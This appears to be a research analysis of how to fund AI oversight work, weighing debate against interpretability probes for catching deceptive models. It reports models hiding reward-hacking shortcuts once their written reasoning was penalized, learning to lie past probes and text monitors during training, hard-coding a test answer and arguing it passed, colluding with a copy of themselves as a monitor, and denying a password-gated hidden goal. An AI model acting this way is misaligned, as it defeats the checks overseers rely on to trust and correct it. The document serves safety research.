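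Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty applied to the model's reasoning. During training, the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%. But the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably responsible.

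If the 26% increase is in the total number of shortcuts, undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled while disclosed ones fell by only about a tenth. A developer who looked only at the wording would have thought the training was working.

Although the incident involved written reasoning rather than a probe on activations, it shows how one mistake can weaken a valuable check. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, an AI judge that read the models' reasoning detected trained-in lies better than the probes did.

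### A debate instead of the costly reviewer

Nobody has run SOLiD with a debate in place of the costly reviewer, so the following is inference. Unlike the simulated reviewer, which was always right, a debate judge will make mistakes. If the probe catches 90% of lies and the judge exposes 75% of those, the labels will penalize only about 68% of all lies. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, GRPO produced mostly lying models when the probe caught that few.

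The comparison is rough, because the outcome also depends on whether the judge's errors follow a pattern. Some probably would, since persuasive style can sway both people and AI judges. The results with SOLiD-Defer also suggest that debate can't improve honesty much at this point in the process, because rejecting every flagged answer seems to work about as well as a perfect review. Debate could still keep truthful answers from being rejected when the probe wrongly flags them, which would matter to a company that also wants its model to be useful.

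Debate might help more if it replaced the cheap reviewers, who create the incentive to lie by preferring undetected lies. Suppose the probe catches 70% of lies, the debate judge exposes 75% of all lies, and their errors are independent. Together they would catch 1 − 0.3 × 0.25, or about 93%, which is in the range where SOLiD produced mostly honest models. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same lies. The company would also have to hold a debate about every answer, and a judge who was wrong about a quarter of truthful answers would penalize those too.

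A trained critic can also adapt, which is an advantage over a fixed probe. If the model develops a new kind of lie, the critic gets more reward by learning to expose it, while the probe keeps missing it until someone retrains the probe. This may be partly why the critic in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment kept the judge reliable for longer. However, that critic also learned to exploit the judge, which is a risk of using a critic that adapts.

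Debate training would probably face the harder conditions in these experiments. Debaters improve by trying out their own arguments and learning which ones win, so their training is much closer to GRPO than to DPO. They may also need to change a lot from the original model to debate well, and a strong KL penalty could prevent that.

### Keeping the probe for checks

The alternative is to base the reward on debate verdicts alone and use the probe only for checks, as in the safety-case design. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to evade the probe. Probes can also monitor models in use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time.

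A probe held back in this way can't stop a model from learning to lie. It can only detect the lying afterwards, when correcting it may mean repeating expensive training. The probe may also become less accurate even if the model hasn't learned to evade it, because any training changes the model's activations. The company should therefore retest the probe on known lies and honest answers from the finished model.

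Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who use one detector in training keep another for checks. The second detector has to be different enough from the first. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one monitor that read text, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and three other text monitors not used in training became 30 to 34% less accurate. If probes behave similarly, a second probe trained on the same examples would be a poor safeguard.

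A probe that has influenced a model's training may still be somewhat useful for checking that model. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, nearly all the answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the alarm threshold used in training. Many of those answers still scored well above truthful ones, so a lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms.

Keeping a probe out of the training reward still leaves some selection for models that evade it, because the company will want to act when the probe flags a model. Suppose half of all training runs produce a dishonest model, and the probe flags 90% of dishonest models and no honest ones. If the company discards every flagged model and retrains from scratch, the model it accepts has about a 9% chance of being dishonest. If 95% of runs produce dishonest models, the chance rises to about 66%, because so few runs produce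 an honest model.

This pressure is still much weaker than in reward training, where each of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs scored about 150,000 answers. Discarding a model uses only one yes-or-no result, which doesn't train the next model. But if the company adjusts its training method after every alarm until the alarms stop, it gradually selects for models that pass the probe, whether or not they are honest. It would learn more by finding out why the flagged model lied and then testing the next one with a check it hasn't used before.

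## Does combining them make the choice between debate and interpretability a false one?

A company can run a debate and a probe on the same answer, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to decide how much of the next million pounds to spend on researching each. Being able to combine them does change how evidence should affect that decision. Poor results from debate are a reason to spend more on probes if either method would be enough by itself, but a reason to spend less on them if oversight needs both.

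### The case for moving money to internals

The argument in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from March 2026, is about black-box monitoring, in which a trusted model checks what another model writes. It doesn't discuss debate. FAR.AI's deception team built three models to show how such monitoring can fail:

- One served as a monitor and judged nearly every transcript accurately. But when a copy of itself had helped somebody develop a bioweapon, it always called the transcript safe, although no label told it which model had written the text.
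- Another received a programming problem with a single test case. It wrote the expected answer into its code and then argued that this was good enough. A weaker monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted the solution even though the researchers had warned it about this trick.
- The last one always used the word "incidentally" when it answered questions about physics. It convincingly denied having any such goal unless the questioner gave a password.

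The researchers designed these models to fail, so the examples show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be. Collusion applies directly to debate, because debaters are often copies of one model. A critic should be good at exposing the programming trick, since it only has to point to the line that contains the stored answer. With the secret goal, a critic who read many physics answers might notice the repeated word. But if a debater's hidden goal had not yet affected anything it wrote, its opponent would have no evidence to point to.

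FAR.AI expects white-box methods to do better here because a model that deceives strategically has to keep its story consistent, which probably requires it to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. A probe that reads those representations doesn't need to be as capable as the model, and it has no goals that the model could appeal to. FAR.AI also cites an exercise at Anthropic in which investigators without access to a model's internals failed to find its hidden behaviour. In AuditBench, however, the most useful tool was a black-box one.

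More controversially, FAR.AI expects probes to be harder for models to evade than text monitors during ordinary reinforcement learning. It argues that training rarely creates entirely new representations, that suppressing existing ones tends to make a model less capable, and that reward acts mainly on outputs. In Wong and colleagues' experiments later that year, models learned to evade both kinds of monitor.

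A lie detector might replace debate in some cases. The developer would ask a model whether it had answered as a fully informed user would expect, write "yes" on the model's behalf, and check whether the detector flags that "yes" as a lie. If this worked, a supervisor could judge a difficult answer without hearing any arguments. FAR.AI says the research isn't advanced enough yet, and nobody knows whether detectors work on statements the model did not choose to make. Even a perfect detector would miss honest mistakes that a critic can catch.

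FAR.AI considers white-box and black-box methods compatible and doesn't want to abandon black-box ones. It notes that white-box tools are currently very cheap to run and argues that they get too little attention for their potential. That is a claim about where additional money should go, so the fact that a company can use both doesn't answer it.

### The case for needing both

In March 2026, Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that debate alone would probably not be enough for high confidence that an advanced system is safe. He thought such confidence would require debate or amplification, plus some white-box component. In amplification, an older scheme by Paul Christiano, people break a hard question into smaller ones, and a model learns to answer the pieces. Irving developed debate as a modification of amplification, so that an opponent could help choose which pieces to examine.

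For the white-box component, Irving had in mind probes, but also tools that trace a model's mechanisms and research on how training shapes them. He added that none of these approaches had fully succeeded, and that "we don't quite know how the two things interact".

The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows why debate and interpretability might both be necessary, since it uses debate theory to show that good play leads to true answers and white-box checks to show that training has produced good play. Resolution, a research nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, similarly argues that debate is useless if training never reaches the safe equilibria that exist in theory, where equilibria are states in which neither debater can gain by playing differently.

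Resolution's founding plan builds on this idea. If two lines of research each succeed only in part, one may supply what the other lacks, so neither would have to solve the whole problem. For example, research on learning might show which moments in training most affect a model's later behaviour, and scalable oversight could then provide the training signal for those moments.

Irving's view is an expert's judgment, and high confidence is a demanding standard. A company that only wanted to catch more sabotage than it does today could make progress with debate or probes alone. His argument also supports funding research on internals in general more than funding lie detectors, because the gap in the safety case is whether training has worked, not whether a given sentence is a lie.

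### A cheaper way to look inside

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes much less work than developing tools to analyze activations. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have compared the two approaches on open models. Irving said on The Cognitive Revolution that access to internals helps somewhat, but is not clearly better than a really good analysis of the written reasoning. He expected this to change over time, and said the institute was trying to predict which detection methods would stop working first.

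The written reasoning of newer models is already less reliable as evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can also leave out what an investigator wants to know. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their activation-to-text tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed these findings with other methods.

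This weakens Irving's reason for caution, which was already nine months old by then. But it mainly strengthens the case for using internals over reading a model's written reasoning, and only indirectly the case for using them over debate. A debate judge evaluates arguments that she can check, such as whether an expired code still works, and she can check them just as well if the debater thought of them silently. She does lose an easy way to find out whether a debater is holding something back. If written reasoning can no longer reveal that, a working probe would be more useful to her than it was in March.

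### What ten more points would buy

Suppose that debate has a 60% chance of becoming good enough to rely on, that probes have a 20% chance, and that these chances are independent. A funder can raise either one by ten percentage points for the same price. The value of each purchase depends on whether safe oversight needs both methods or only one of them:

| | Oversight needs both | Either is enough |
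|---|---|---|
| Chance of success now | 12% | 68% |
| After ten more points on probes | 18% | 72% |
| After ten more points on debate | 14% | 76% |

If oversight needs both methods, better probes help only when debate works, which is 60% of the time, so improving probes by ten points raises the overall success rate by 6 points. Improving debate by ten points raises it by only 2, because probes work just 20% of the time. If either method is enough, better probes help only when debate fails, so a ten-point improvement adds 4 points if made to probes and 8 if made to debate. The funder should therefore back the weaker method if both are necessary and the stronger one if either is enough.

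In reality, progress won't cost the same in both fields. With these numbers, if oversight needs both methods, probes are the better purchase when a pound buys more than a third as much progress on them as on debate. If either method is enough, a pound has to buy more than twice as much progress on probes as on debate. Between those ratios, two funders who disagree only about whether oversight needs both methods or just one could make opposite decisions.

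If a funder thinks the two cases are equally likely, a ten-point improvement in either probes or debate adds 5 points of success on average. If the funder could find out which case applies before spending the money, the average gain would be 7 points, because the money would go to probes in one case and to debate in the other. Research on how the methods combine can therefore be worth paying for even if it improves neither of them.

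#### When the simple version fails

Diminishing returns can make the question less important. If the first investment in a method adds ten percentage points to its chance of success and a second adds only three, the funder should split the money whether oversight needs both methods or only one. If it needs both, one investment in each gives a 21% chance of success, compared with 19.8% for putting everything into probes. If either is enough, the split gives 79%, compared with 78.4% for putting everything into debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that diminishing returns are one reason Resolution would keep several lines of research going even if one was doing better than the others.

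Correlated failures have the opposite effect. On The Cognitive Revolution, Irving warned that the practical safety methods now in use, including monitoring and white-box detectors, could all fail for the same reason. He thinks the methods fail in different ways at first, but that developers then train away the problems they can see, leaving the ones that every method misses.

In the extreme case, probes would work only where debate also worked. If either method were enough, the chance of success would then be 60% instead of 68%. Raising the probes' chance of success by ten points would add nothing, while raising debate's by ten would add the full ten. If oversight needed both methods, the reverse would be true. So the more the failures overlap, the more harm it does to misjudge whether oversight needs one method or both.

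The methods may also address different dangers. If half of the expected harm comes from honest mistakes that only debate can expose, and half from hidden sabotage that only probes can detect, raising either method's detection rate by ten percentage points prevents another 5% of the harm. This is true however well the other method works, so the two are neither complements nor substitutes. If sabotage accounts for 80% of the harm, the same improvement prevents four times as much harm when made to probes as when made to debate.

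Which of these cases applies depends partly on the design of the system. Catching a lie takes both methods if a probe selects which answers get a debate, but only one if a company rejects every answer that either the probe or the judge flags. The safety case needs both methods. A funder therefore has to know what kind of system the research is for.

### Findings that should move the money

The same example shows how new evidence should change the decision. The table gives the points of success that ten more points on each method would add:

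| What the funder learns | Needs both: probes | Needs both: debate | Either is enough: probes | Either is enough: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Debate's chance is 40%, not 60% | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Debate's chance is only 10% | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Probes' chance is 50%, not 20% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Probes' chance is 70% | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If either method alone is enough for oversight, bad news about debate justifies a move to probes only once debate looks less likely to succeed than probes do. A fall in debate's chances from 60% to 40% isn't sufficient if probes' chances are lower still. If oversight needs both methods, bad news about debate makes probes less valuable, and very bad news would favour spending on debate, because debate would have become the main obstacle. Good news about probes supports more spending on probes if either method is enough, and more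 spending on debate if both are necessary.

A funder who believes that oversight needs both debate and interpretability would have a good reason to move money to research on model internals if a debate protocol worked. If honest debaters kept winning long debates against skilled liars, including debates with obfuscated arguments, the main remaining doubt would be whether training had made the models debate honestly, and white-box research would have to resolve that.

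A funder who thinks either method is enough on its own should look for a probe that outperforms debate on the hard cases. The probe would have to detect lies that a model learned to tell in training, keep working on debate speeches, and raise few enough false alarms to be useful when lies are rare. Proof that no practical protocol can overcome obfuscated arguments would also justify a shift away from debate, because debate would then be less likely to succeed.

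Some results should shift very little funding under either assumption. A probe's high AUROC on prompted lies that resemble its training data is weak evidence that it would work on a deceptive debater. Short debates between current models are equally weak evidence of how well debate could work at its best. Irving said on The Cognitive Revolution that AI developers had done hardly any work on obfuscated arguments, and he regretted several earlier years in which almost nobody worked on debate. Debate's disappointing record may therefore partly reflect how little people have tried.

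The failures of white-box tools in AuditBench and CHIVE are more informative, because they show that people can't yet count on such tools to improve an investigator's conclusions. The funder who needs both methods would have reason to pay for improving these tools, while the one who needs only one method would have reason to spend the money elsewhere.

The benefits of improving a probe may also come in jumps. In the SOLiD experiments with GRPO, models mostly lied until the probe caught about 70 to 75% of lies. In that setting, raising a probe's detection rate from 40% to 50% would have had almost no effect, but a similar increase near the threshold could have led training to produce an honest model instead of a dishonest one. The ten points in the example are percentage points of probability that a method ends up good enough, so a funder can't infer them directly from a probe's test scores.

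None of these results shows whether the methods complement each other. The four-arm experiment would provide more direct evidence by measuring the interaction term. It would take about 4,240 judgments, which would cost little compared with a research programme in either field. However, it would test only today's judges, models and probes. A judge might find debate and probes redundant on a set of test questions even though a safety case for a much stronger system would need both.

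### What institutions are paying for

The UK AI Security Institute has supported both fields. Its alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million research fund, and *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes the team's own work on debate protocols. The fund's research agenda also covers model internals. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks whether researchers could combine activation monitoring with deliberate interrogation, a question on which the institute knew of no earlier work. Interrogation can direct a model to a specific claim, and the model's activations might reveal a lie even if it lies convincingly. This resembles cross-examining a debater while running a probe, except that interrogation does not need a second model to argue the other side.

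The same agenda includes the question of whether training a model to keep secrets makes white-box methods more effective. If it did, probes would work best on the models that are hardest to expose through debate, and the two methods would tend to fail in different cases. This would be the opposite of the correlated failure Irving fears, so the answer would be valuable to a funder.

The recent changes at the AI companies have been within interpretability. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had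 made a year earlier. These decisions favour the kinds of tools that a hybrid design would use, but they are not evidence against debate, because neither team was choosing between debate and interpretability.

Interpretability also attracts commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has talked with the interpretability start-up Goodfire about acquiring it or forming a partnership.

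Resolution, which hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, is moving in another direction. Its founding plan lists debate and theories of how models learn and what they know as areas of interest, but has no programme on deception probes. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his best guess for what will work is a combination of scalable oversight, an understanding of learning, and research on the personalities that models acquire in training, with each "fitting each other's holes". Resolution was founded on the idea that methods complement each other, but it still has to choose which ones to pursue, and it has not chosen probes to complement debate.

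This pattern gives an independent funder a reason to look closely at work the companies are unlikely to pay for. The companies need monitors for their own models and will probably keep developing them, but they have done little on obfuscated arguments. Their spending on interpretability also may not cover the work a hybrid needs. FAR.AI wants much larger and more varied datasets to test whether probes generalize, and it complains that outside researchers can't see what the companies already know about how well their monitors work. It's possible that nobody will test probes on debate speeches, because debate researchers have little reason to build probes and probe researchers have little reason to stage debates.

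Funders can also move money between fields faster than researchers can change fields. A complexity theorist who works on debate can't quickly become an expert on activations. Resolution's founders say a shortage of experienced researchers is already making it hard to spend the funding available for new alignment organisations. A funder who cuts debate to pay for probes may therefore lose the debate research at once and wait years for the extra work on probes.
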